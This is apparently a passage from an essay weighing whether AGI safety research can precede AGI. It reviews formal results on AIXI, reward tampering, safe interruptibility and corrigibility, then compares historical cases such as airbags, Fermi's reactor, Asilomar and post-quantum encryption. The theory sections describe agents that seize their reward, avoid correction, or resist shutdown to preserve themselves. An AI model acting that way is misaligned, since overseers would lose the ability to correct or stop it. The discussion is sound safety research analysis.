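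Narayanan and Kapoor's examples and Collingridge's dilemma concern the setting. So does the problem of writing a specification, because what an AGI should do depends on what people ask of it. Nordmann's criticism fits here loosely, since he wanted ethicists to start from present needs, but he was more concerned with how people spend their attention than with missing knowledge. Roache's reply to him is also about what deserves attention.

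Goertzel plans to study artificial toddlers, Wang expects people to learn from baby AGIs, and Karnofsky distrusts plans that nobody can try out. All three are concerned with having a system to test. Researchers can use conceptual arguments to work out what to test for, but they still need the system. If Littman's objection is that no such system exists yet, the question is whether experiments on weaker AI are a good enough substitute, and the number of safety papers is relevant only if some of them report such experiments.

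## Mathematical safety work on idealised agents

By 2015, safety researchers had been studying a theory of AGI for years, although Littman's objection assumes they had none to work with. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent (a mathematical model of a perfect learner that researchers study by proof and do not build).

### AIXI

In each turn, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know how its surroundings work, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It discards programs that conflict with its experience so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. Then it chooses the plan with the highest weighted average reward across them.

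In symbols, AIXI follows the plan π that makes this sum largest:

Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *R*(*q*, π)

The sum runs over every program *q* that fits AIXI's experience. ℓ(*q*) is the length of the program in bits, and *R*(*q*, π) is the total reward AIXI would collect by following plan π, up to some chosen future time, if *q* correctly described its surroundings. A plan specifies an action for everything AIXI might observe. Hutter's own formula, explained in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), does the same calculation one turn at a time.

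Suppose only two programs fit the observations so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so AIXI treats the shorter one as eight times as likely. If the next observation contradicts the shorter program, AIXI drops it and relies on the other.

Nobody can run AIXI, partly because it would have to search through infinitely many programs, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out. A shorter list would not solve the problem, because no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce its next output or run forever. Hutter wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI is more a definition than an algorithm, since it is "only limit-computable". This means a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody could be sure that they had settled.

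AIXI is a theory of what a perfect agent would do, but it does not explain how to build one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, compares it to thermodynamics, from which an engineer cannot immediately work out how to build a modern engine. AIXI does set an upper limit on performance, since no agent can earn more reward on average across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more.

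This resembles the mechanics of car crashes, which physicists understood before anyone drove a car. But a passenger's body has to obey the laws of mechanics, whereas a real AGI might behave quite unlike AIXI. Even AIXI can do badly if it starts with the wrong weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of an agent that strongly believes it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from a routine. It never departs from the routine, so it never finds out that its belief is wrong.

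AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it models only computable environments and is not itself computable. This affects safety directly, since AIXI cannot represent the possibility that somebody might alter or switch off the machine it runs on. Safety researchers have had to modify the theory to study these possibilities.

*Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, which proposes a safer relative of AIXI, argues that "future AI" is too informal an idea to evaluate, and that unless researchers substitute a well-defined algorithm, "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". Littman had a similar worry in 2017, when he complained that nobody was checking safety researchers' conclusions. Other researchers can check a proof, although it can only establish what follows from its assumptions.

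### An agent that can tamper with its reward

AIXI's only aim is reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered what such an agent would do if it could alter its reward before receiving it. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and its surroundings, which the agent could program to change anything it observes, including its reward.

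Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

- Trying to use the box is worth at least *P*, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it doesn't.
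- Leaving the box alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), because the agent gets *r* if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it doesn't.

The agent will therefore use the box once *P* is greater than *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which simplifies to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*). The proof compares the worst case for tampering with the best case for honest work. If tampering still has the higher expected reward, an agent that maximises expected reward will tamper, however it does its calculations.

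For example, suppose a cleaning robot can either clean or tamper. It expects an average reward of 0.6 for cleaning and thinks there is an 80% chance that the box exists. Tampering is worth at least 0.8 and cleaning is worth at most 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, so the robot tampers. By Ring and Orseau's formula, it is certain to tamper whenever *P* is above 1/1.4, or about 71%. If cleaning yields 0.6 whether or not the box exists, the robot will tamper whenever *P* is above 60%.

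This calculation covers a single step, and a robot that plans further ahead needs much less confidence that the box exists. Suppose it has 100 steps left and can use one of them to test whether the box exists. If the attempt works, it collects 100. If not, it goes back to cleaning and collects 0.6 × 99 = 59.4. Cleaning throughout would earn 60. The attempt is worthwhile when 100*P* + 59.4(1 − *P*) is greater than 60, which means any *P* above about 1.5%.

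Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments", since they did not prove all of them rigorously. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that there is a box. Of the four kinds of agent they examined, those that seek reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions would use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using it, because it would learn nothing about the world from output it had programmed itself.

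They then let the environment change the agent's code. In one simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The reward-seeking agent can give itself full reward at every step, so it loses reward only if something replaces its code. An agent that has stopped caring about its task can still have a strong reason to resist shutdown.

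*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) claims more cautiously that a standard reward-maximising agent *may* have an incentive to tamper with its reward function. It has none, for example, if it already gets full reward whatever happens. The paper uses diagrams with arrows from the agent's actions to everything those actions can affect. If no chain of arrows leads from an action, through the reward function, to the agent's score, the agent has no incentive to tamper with the function. If there is such a chain, the agent may have an incentive, but the diagram alone cannot show that it does.

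Everitt and colleagues also studied ways to remove the incentive. A standard agent scores each future step by whatever reward function will be in place at that step, so it can gain by installing a more generous one. In a design they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent scores all future steps by its current reward function, so installing a more generous one adds nothing to the score.

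They illustrate the difference with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the error. The agent can also step on tiles that change the function directly. The standard agent uses the tiles to make both objects rewarding and collects both. An agent that scores the future by its current function leaves the tiles alone, but it avoids the user, since a correction would make it stop collecting rocks. The designer can remove this incentive too by having the agent plan as though a correction would not affect its later actions. The agent then neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles.

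This last version is a safety mechanism of the kind Littman thought premature. It requires the reward to depend only on the state of the world and the reward function to affect nothing except the agent. The second condition fails if other people can read the function, because the agent may then have a reason to change it to gain more of their trust. An engineer can check whether a particular system meets these conditions, though Everitt and colleagues accept that systems often will not.

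Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, identified a problem for agents that must learn their goal from rewards. If people send a large reward when a room is clean, the agent may conclude that they wanted a clean room, or that sending the reward itself satisfied them. No observation can refute the second idea, so the agent has a reason to take control of the reward. The argument relies on several assumptions about the agent. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or planning only a short way ahead, as one remedy. In the cleaning example, cutting the robot's planning horizon from 100 steps to one raises the threshold for tampering from 1.5% to 60%, but it also prevents the robot from doing work that takes more than one step to produce a reward.

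Released AI systems already do reward hacking, scoring well on a measure without doing what people intended. Everitt and colleagues define tampering more narrowly, as interference with the process that produces the reward, so finding a loophole in a badly chosen measure does not count as tampering.

### Why some learning rules ignore interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives no reward. Outdoor work therefore yields an average reward of only 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

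Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's chosen action with one the designer picked, such as stopping. The probability that the agent obeys an interruption rises towards 1 over time. It can't start at 1, because if people always stop the agent at the same place, it may never learn what lies beyond.

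They call an agent safely interruptible if, under some such schedule, interruptions do not affect what it eventually learns. More exactly, the behaviour it would choose for itself must become as good as the best behaviour in a world without interruptions. This must hold whatever triggers the interruptions and whatever the designer makes the agent do during them.

Two standard learning rules give opposite results. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the program moves the relevant entry towards a target. If the step brought a reward *r* and led to a new situation *s*′, the targets are:

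- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ × the highest value of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for any action *a*′
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the operator interrupts in situation *s*′, Sarsa uses the value of the forced action. After enough interruptions, its table gives *s*′ a low value, and the agent avoids it. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in *s*′, even if the operator prevented the agent from taking it.

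Orseau and Armstrong use an example with discount factor γ = 0.5 to prove that Sarsa can fail. The agent can repeat a steady action with a reward of 0.9 each time, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + ... = 1.8. It can instead take an action that has a reward of 1 and leads to a second situation, where it can keep receiving 1 per step. Without interruptions, this option is worth 2. If the operator interrupts in the second situation at least half the time and forces an action with no reward, the value falls to 1.75 or less. Sarsa then settles on the steady action and never enters the situation where the operator could interrupt it. Q-learning's estimate for the second option stays at 2.

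The proof that Q-learning is safe relies on an older theorem, which says that an agent's Q-learning table approaches the correct values if the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, regardless of why it took those actions. Orseau and Armstrong therefore only had to show that interruptions leave enough room for exploration, which is true if the probability of obeying rises slowly enough. Their argument draws on a 2000 paper, which Littman co-wrote, about the convergence of learning rules. They also found a simple repair for Sarsa, in which the program updates the table after an interruption with an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator forced on it.

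They then turned to much more capable agents. AIXI may stop exploring too soon, so they adapted a related idealised agent that explores at random. They proved that it satisfies a weaker version of the definition in any computable, deterministic environment. This is a counterexample to the idea that every sufficiently intelligent agent will learn to resist interruption.

The theorems describe what happens in the long run, and an agent could spend a long time avoiding its operator first. The result for Q-learning also assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the agent can recover from any mistake. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether their approach would work for policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and need no table of values. Developers now train language models with descendants of these methods, so the proofs do not cover today's most capable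 systems.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the idea to groups of agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included a test for it in a set for learning programs, alongside tests for reward gaming and unwanted side effects. Each test includes a measure of safe behaviour that the program cannot see.

### Corrigibility

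Nate Soares and three colleagues had approached shutdown differently in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, and that neither prevents people from pressing it nor tries to make them press it. The agent also had to pass this behaviour on to any agents it built.

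Their main proposal was to compensate the agent for shutting down. Suppose it expects a score of 10 from its normal task and 2 from shutting down. The designer adds 8 to its score if someone presses the button, so it expects 10 either way. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the button or by otherwise changing the chance that someone presses it.

By the same calculation, if keeping the button working lowers the agent's expected score by 0.1, to 9.9, the agent will let the button break. It also has no reason to give up any of its score to pass the button on to a new agent that it builds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* explains that this is a problem because the original agent might shut down while its helpers, which never received the shutdown signal, keep running. Soares and his colleagues concluded that none of their proposals met all of their requirements.

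They had not expected to install such a button in a real machine. In a passage that *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* quotes, they call their techniques "toy models" for learning how to avoid bad incentives. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) is more ambitious. It argues that this kind of compensation would still work on an agent far more capable than its controllers, and that people could apply it to a reward too complex for them to understand. Designers would then need less of the understanding that Littman considered necessary. But they would still need access to the quantity the agent maximises, and developers of language models do not write such a quantity into the finished model.

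AI companies have adopted the concept without the formula. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee, correct or shut them down, though they may object. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, forbids its models to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals in themselves. Both companies write these instructions in ordinary prose and train their models to follow them. Neither document contains a compensation term or a proof that the model will comply.

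### The verdict of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had produced much of the early theory. In 2017 MIRI began a new and mostly unpublished programme, which it hoped would find foundations for AI whose goals people could align with their own, without relying on the methods behind modern machine learning. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, by then its executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame how MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

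This is some evidence for Littman, since a well-funded group had not found what it was looking for after years of work. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in 2020 alone, though some of that was for moving staff during the pandemic. But the failed project was separate from the work on AIXI, and MIRI kept supporting other theoretical research. In the same update, it praised infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents whose list of hypotheses may not include the true one.

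In 2020, MIRI's research leaders were already pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from across the field. In January 2024, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It made public communication and policy its main work, saying it had become relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development. That December, MIRI said it still supported some alignment research.

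Littman and MIRI both doubt that theorists will produce a safety mechanism in time. Littman thinks AGI is so far off that the work is premature, while MIRI fears that AGI will arrive before the work is finished. If MIRI is right about the timing, waiting for a better understanding of AGI would leave researchers with even less time.

### Defenders of the theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, disagreed with MIRI's change of direction. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that a policy to delay dangerous AI only provides more time, and that the most important use of that time is to develop a mathematical theory of agents. Kosoy's programme starts from AIXI and tries to add what AIXI lacks. The programme does not focus on deep learning, because nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works and today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to AGI.

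Genewein and colleagues argue instead, in a 2026 paper, that AIXI helps to explain existing AI. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and better prediction is mathematically equivalent to better compression. Training a large model on varied text can therefore be seen as a rough approximation to AIXI's search for short programs that fit the data. AIXI also plans, and developers now add something similar when they train models to act or give them time to search for an answer.

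If this account is right, it weakens Littman's view that many conceptual breakthroughs separate present AI from AGI. But Genewein and colleagues call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and acknowledge that AIXI theory is not the main force behind modern AI. They also think engineers may build superintelligence before anyone unites the theory with the practice of deep learning.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the AIXI framework to agents that are part of the world they reason about and share it with other agents. Unlike AIXI, these agents can represent themselves, but the ideal agent is still impractical to build.

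### Scoping, mechanisms and proofs

Much of what happened fits Littman's distinction between scoping and mechanisms. The warnings that agents might seize their reward or resist shutdown have lasted, and companies now write rules against resisting shutdown. The compensation formula, however, has not become a standard part of AI products. Safe interruptibility is a partial exception, because engineers can use it with Q-learning today. But Q-learning was already familiar in 2016, so Littman could accept that result as research on existing systems and still doubt that it would help with AGI.

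It is harder to say how much the mathematics contributed to the warnings. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008, mostly in words, that an AI with goals would try to protect itself, and companies might have written the same rules without any theorems. The mathematics contributed most clearly to the evaluation of safety mechanisms. Calculation shows that an agent compensated for shutdown will let the shutdown button break, so compensation is not the complete solution it seems to be. That conclusion applies to any agent that maximises a score with this compensation added, and Soares and his colleagues reached it without an AGI to test. Littman's word "futile" is too strong for research that can rule out a bad safeguard before anyone relies on it.

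## Historical cases of safety work done before a technology existed

Theorists can show that a safeguard would fail even when there is no machine to test it on. Littman's comparison is about the harder task of designing a safeguard that works, and engineers in several fields have attempted this before the technology existed. The airbag itself has a longer and stranger history than his comparison suggests.

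### Airbags

The German inventor Walter Linderer applied for an airbag patent in October 1951, about ten months before the American John Hetrick did, according to the website Explain that Stuff. Hetrick received his patent in August 1953 and Linderer his that November. People had been driving cars for more than sixty years by then, so the airbag came after the car, as Littman assumed.

Neither inventor had a bag that would work in a crash. According to PistonHeads, nobody could trigger the bag reliably, and compressed air filled it too slowly. In 1967 the engineer Allen Breed developed a sensor in which a magnet held a steel ball in place, according to drives.today's *First production car with driver and passenger airbags 1974 Oldsmobile Toronado*. In a collision, the sensor set off a small charge of sodium azide, which filled the bag in less than 30 milliseconds. Invention & Technology's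 *The Rough Road To Air Bags* explains that later systems guarded against false alarms by requiring two sensors to close before the bag would inflate, one at the front of the car and a separate "safing" sensor, usually in the passenger compartment.

General Motors sold as many as 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then stopped, saying customers weren't interested. *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 review by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the regulations that followed. A 1984 rule required manufacturers to phase in automatic protection between 1987 and 1990, but they could install automatic seat belts instead of airbags. In 1991 Congress made airbags compulsory for the driver and front passenger in all cars built after 1 September 1997, and in light trucks a year later.

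NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved 27,022 people in the United States between 1987 and July 2008. It also attributes more than 290 deaths since 1990 to airbags that inflated in minor or moderate crashes. That is about 93 lives saved for each person killed, but the ratio was much worse for passengers. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 164 passengers, and it had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child.

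The deaths resulted from assumptions regulators and manufacturers had made about the person in the seat. Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, so the bag had to protect people without them. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) describes the official test, in which a car hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour with unbelted dummies the size of an average man in the front. An 80-kilogram man at that speed has about 7,200 joules of kinetic energy, and the bag has to absorb much more of it if he isn't wearing a belt. The bag also has to fill within 50 milliseconds, before he leaves his seat.

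Manufacturers met these requirements with bags that burst out at high pressure. The bags were safe for a man sitting well back, but could kill anyone within two or three inches as they opened. A baby in a rear-facing seat was always that close. Unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers sat near the wheel to reach the pedals.

Researchers had seen in the laboratory in the 1970s that airbags could endanger children. Kahane cites a 1972 paper on what an airbag does to a child who is out of position, published before General Motors sold its first airbag cars. In 1980 NHTSA weighed the risk against the expected benefits and concluded that airbags would still give small children substantial protection. But crash records from the 1990s showed that children up to about the age of ten were more likely to die if their seat had an airbag. NHTSA had underestimated a risk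 it already knew about.

Seat belt use also rose after engineers had designed the airbags, from 14% of drivers in 1983 to about 60% of people by the early 1990s, so fewer people needed such a forceful bag. In 1997 NHTSA allowed a gentler test, and manufacturers reduced the airbags' peak pressure by an average of 13%. In the redesigned cars, airbags killed children in survivable crashes at a rate 83% lower than in older cars over the same years. Adults' risk of death did not change significantly.

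This is the best historical support for Littman's claim that safety depends on context. But the engineers already had the car, which they had been improving for a century. They lacked accurate information about who would sit in it, how close to the airbag they would sit, and whether they would wear a seat belt. Waiting until the machine exists doesn't provide that information, and researchers in 1972 got some of it from experiments before airbags went on sale.

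### Gliders and turbojets

The Wright brothers worked out how to control an aeroplane before they had one with an engine. Their best-known predecessor, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal, made about two thousand glides, steering by swinging his body. He died in 1896 after his glider stalled. Wilbur Wright thought builders understood wings and engines better than they understood balance. In 1899 he tested a kite whose wings he could twist from the ground to make it roll left or right.

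The brothers then built gliders large enough to carry a person. Their 1902 glider had a fixed vertical tail at first, and in some turns it slid sideways into the sand. Orville suggested a movable rudder, which they linked to the twisting of the wings. With this and an elevator at the front, the pilot could control the glider's rotation in all three directions. They made hundreds of glides that autumn. In March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight, they applied for a patent on the control system with drawings of a machine that had no engine.

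The Wrights designed a lasting safety mechanism for a machine that nobody had built. Pilots still control roll, pitch and yaw, although hinged flaps have replaced twisting wings. This was possible because a glider shares most of an aeroplane's design, and air flows over a wing in much the same way with or without an engine. The Wrights could not use gliders to learn about the dangers that came with the engine. In 1908 a propeller split on an aeroplane Orville was flying, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, died in the crash.

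Yann LeCun picked 1930 as a year in which nobody could have said how to make a turbojet safe. In January 1930 Frank Whittle, a young officer in the Royal Air Force, applied for a patent on a turbojet. He had the thermodynamics he needed, and Alan Griffith, a British government engineer, had worked out a theory of turbine blades in 1926. Whittle lacked money and metal that could withstand the heat and stress. So the "semi credible design" that LeCun asks for existed on paper in 1930.

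LeCun is right about most of what came later. When Whittle first ran an engine, in April 1937, it raced out of control even after he had closed the fuel valve, because leaked fuel had collected inside. Someone studying the patent in 1930 could have predicted that a blade might break and that the casing should catch it. The pool of fuel would have been much harder to predict, because it depended on that particular engine's plumbing.

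### The first reactor

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite blocks and uranium, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Nobody had run a self-sustaining chain reaction before, but the team had prepared several ways to stop one. They could push in rods covered with cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Instruments would release one rod automatically if the reaction grew too strong. Another rod hung from a rope, which a physicist stood ready to cut with an axe. Three men waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it.

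The team knew what these safeguards had to do because they could describe the danger with one number, *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After *n* generations, the reaction has changed by a factor of *k* to the power *n*, so it dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. In a graphite pile, a generation lasts about a thousandth of a second. If *k* were 1.001, the reaction would grow each second by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7, which is too fast for anyone to control reliably by hand.

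Physicists had discovered in 1939 that fission releases a small share of its neutrons late, some of them by many seconds. For uranium the share is about 0.65%. As long as *k* exceeds 1 by less than this, the reaction cannot keep growing without the late neutrons, so they limit how fast it grows. At *k* = 1.001, the reaction takes about a minute to grow as much as it would in a second if all the neutrons were released immediately, which is slow enough for a person to control it with a rod.

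Fermi's group had also measured about thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. In such a pile, the number of neutrons coming from a steady source is multiplied by 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The physicists could therefore watch the count rise as they added layers and predict when *k* would reach 1 while the pile was still below that point. On the day of the experiment, the automatic rod dropped too early because its threshold was set too low, which showed them that the rod worked before they needed it.

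Control rods have remained standard, but engineers have to check them again for each new reactor design, because a sound principle does not guarantee that every version will be safe. The rods at Chernobyl had graphite sections at their lower ends. When operators pressed the emergency shutdown button in 1986, the graphite briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core, shortly before the reactor exploded.

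### Szilard's warnings

Leo Szilard, who later worked with Fermi on the chain reaction, thought of it in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In a recollection printed in The New York Review of Books, he described realizing that if an element split when it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know how to find one.

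Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, studied Szilard in 2015 to find out whether early action on a risk can work. Sceptics had suggested that AI safety belongs to a class of efforts that rarely succeed. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, part of the same project, describes the efforts in this class: the problem is new, the prediction is complicated, and few respected scientists are worried. In these efforts, the remedy also has little other use, nobody can tell along the way whether it is working, and the work starts at least fifteen years in advance.

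Szilard's patent on the chain reaction is a fairly good example of safety work done before a technology existed. He filed it in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and other scientists took little interest in the danger for at least five years. The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. According to the summary of Grace's findings in MIRI's *New report* (2015), it is unclear whether Szilard wanted to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and the patent achieved neither.

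Szilard's campaign to persuade physicists to withhold their results went better. Many agreed, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several governments then started weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that the delay may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons. The letter Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee, but the committee does not appear to be why the American programme later accelerated.

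Fermi's cadmium rods worked the first time because they acted on neutrons, whose behavior the theory described. Szilard understood the threat precisely but had little success in preventing it, because secrecy depended on physicists, editors and governments. He could not use a theory of neutrons to predict whether Joliot-Curie would cooperate.

### The Asilomar rules

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They planned to put the combined DNA into living *E. coli*, but Berg called this off after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected. The following year, biologists learned of a method that made such recombinant DNA much easier to produce. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until a conference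 could assess the risks.

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied with the pause in genetics experiments. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with rules. It ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank with precautions, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The rules became the basis of official US guidelines in July 1976, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. Companies also followed them voluntarily.

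The scientists of 1975 already had the technique but only a vague idea of the threat. Some argued from natural selection that artificial organisms would be feeble, and others imagined what might happen if gut bacteria changed worldwide. The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. According to Distillations, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the call for a pause but later dismissed it as "a silly emotional response". Grace found that experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known better.

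We therefore cannot say how well the rules would have worked. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed. Grace uses an example to show why the type of danger matters. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. The procedures halve the problem if the organism causes a stomach ache, but only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. The general improvement in laboratory safety was useful anyway, because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes.

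Grace found that the organisers of Asilomar, which is often cited as a model of foresight, were dealing with experiments that were already feasible. One organiser, David Baltimore, told her that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. She found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technique and prepared for it. The case therefore fits Littman's advice better than his critics', since the scientists waited until they had the technology and then acted within about two years.

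A drawback of waiting was that by 1975 the people judging the risk wanted to get on with their experiments. Berg noticed that scientists readily saw danger in other people's work but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained his worries away if the research had been his.

### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to reverse the multiplication. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to process information, could do so efficiently. Nobody had built a working quantum computer at the time.

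Shor's method factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. For example, when successive powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, then 1, 2, 4, 8 again. The pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four gives the exponent 2, and 2² − 1 and 2² + 1 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. An ordinary computer would take far too long to find the pattern for a number hundreds of digits long, but a large quantum computer could find it quickly.

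Shor had specified which problems would become easy, so cryptographers could start work on a defence straight away by looking for problems that would stay hard. Robert McEliece had already published a scheme based on error-correcting codes in 1978, and nobody had found an efficient quantum attack on it. Other researchers turned to lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is hard, and no efficient quantum method is known.

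In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals from around the world for encryption and signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, and asked other cryptographers to attack them. One promising candidate, SIKE, was unbroken until 2022, when two mathematicians broke it in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, using mathematics that the designers had not considered. NIST published the first three standards from this process in August 2024.

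By 2026 major browsers and websites were using ML-KEM, one of the new methods designed to resist quantum computers, alongside older encryption. Replacing digital signatures was taking longer, and NIST's draft timetable would end approval of the vulnerable methods in 2035. No publicly known quantum computer could yet break the keys in everyday use, so the defence was in use before the threat existed but had not been tested against it.

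Cryptographers had a reason to start early, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them later. Michele Mosca, a researcher in the field, expressed this as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until someone has a suitable quantum computer. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will leak. If data must stay secret for 20 years, the replacement takes 10 and the quantum computer arrives in 25, then messages sent just before the replacement is complete will be exposed for the last five of their 20 years.

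Encryption designed to resist quantum computers is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a safety mechanism can't be developed before the machine exists. It doesn't require any change to the quantum computer, so its designers had to know what such a machine could calculate but not how to build one. The closest equivalent for AGI would be to strengthen whatever an AGI might attack, such as the software that runs banks and power stations. But nobody can state what an AGI will be able to do as exactly as Shor stated what a quantum computer could factor.

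### Guidelines for machines that never came

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines that would build things molecule by molecule and make copies of themselves. He warned that if such a replicator escaped, its descendants might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The Foresight Institute, a non-profit Drexler co-founded, drafted safety guidelines at a workshop in 1999 and revised them until 2006.

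The guidelines contained specific design rules. A replicator should be unable to copy itself in a natural environment, for example because it needs a component that nature doesn't supply. Designers should avoid letting replicators evolve, and the instructions a replicator passes to its copies should be free of errors. But nobody built a replicator of this kind. In 2004 Drexler himself, writing with Chris Phoenix, argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-standing replicators. Most products sold as nanotechnology turned out to be fine particles and coatings. Their main risk is that they may be toxic, and the rules about copying don't address that.

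The rule that a replicator should depend on a component missing from its environment has been useful in biology. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s already depended on nutrients that were scarce outside the laboratory, and in 2015 two groups of biologists engineered *E. coli* that cannot live without an artificial amino acid. The idea works for bacteria, which exist and copy themselves, but it has not yet been needed for Drexler's machines, which nobody has built.

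Lewis (2009), in a talk to a workshop on nanotechnology and ethics, proposed holding a conference like Asilomar once self-replicating nanotechnology is imminent. He thought Asilomar had succeeded because its organisers kept to one immediate question, how to protect public health, which science could in principle answer. On that view, the Foresight guidelines came too soon, though writing them took only some meetings and several drafts.

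### What the successes have in common

| Case | What existed | Theory available | Proposal | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane control, 1899–1903 | Kites and gliders | Incomplete aerodynamics, which the Wrights improved with their own tests | Separate control of roll, pitch and yaw | Yes, from the first powered flight |
| Turbojet, 1930 | A design on paper | Thermodynamics and early turbine theory | An engine, with no notable safety mechanism | Most safeguards came after engines ran |
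| First reactor, 1942 | Piles too small to sustain a reaction | Measured neutron physics | Cadmium rods and emergency shutdown | Yes, on the first day |
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | The technique itself | General biology, with little to say about the risk | Sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | Yes, against a danger that barely existed |
| Quantum-resistant encryption, 1994–2024 | No quantum computer able to break real keys | An exact account of what one could calculate | New encryption methods | Yes, ahead of the threat |
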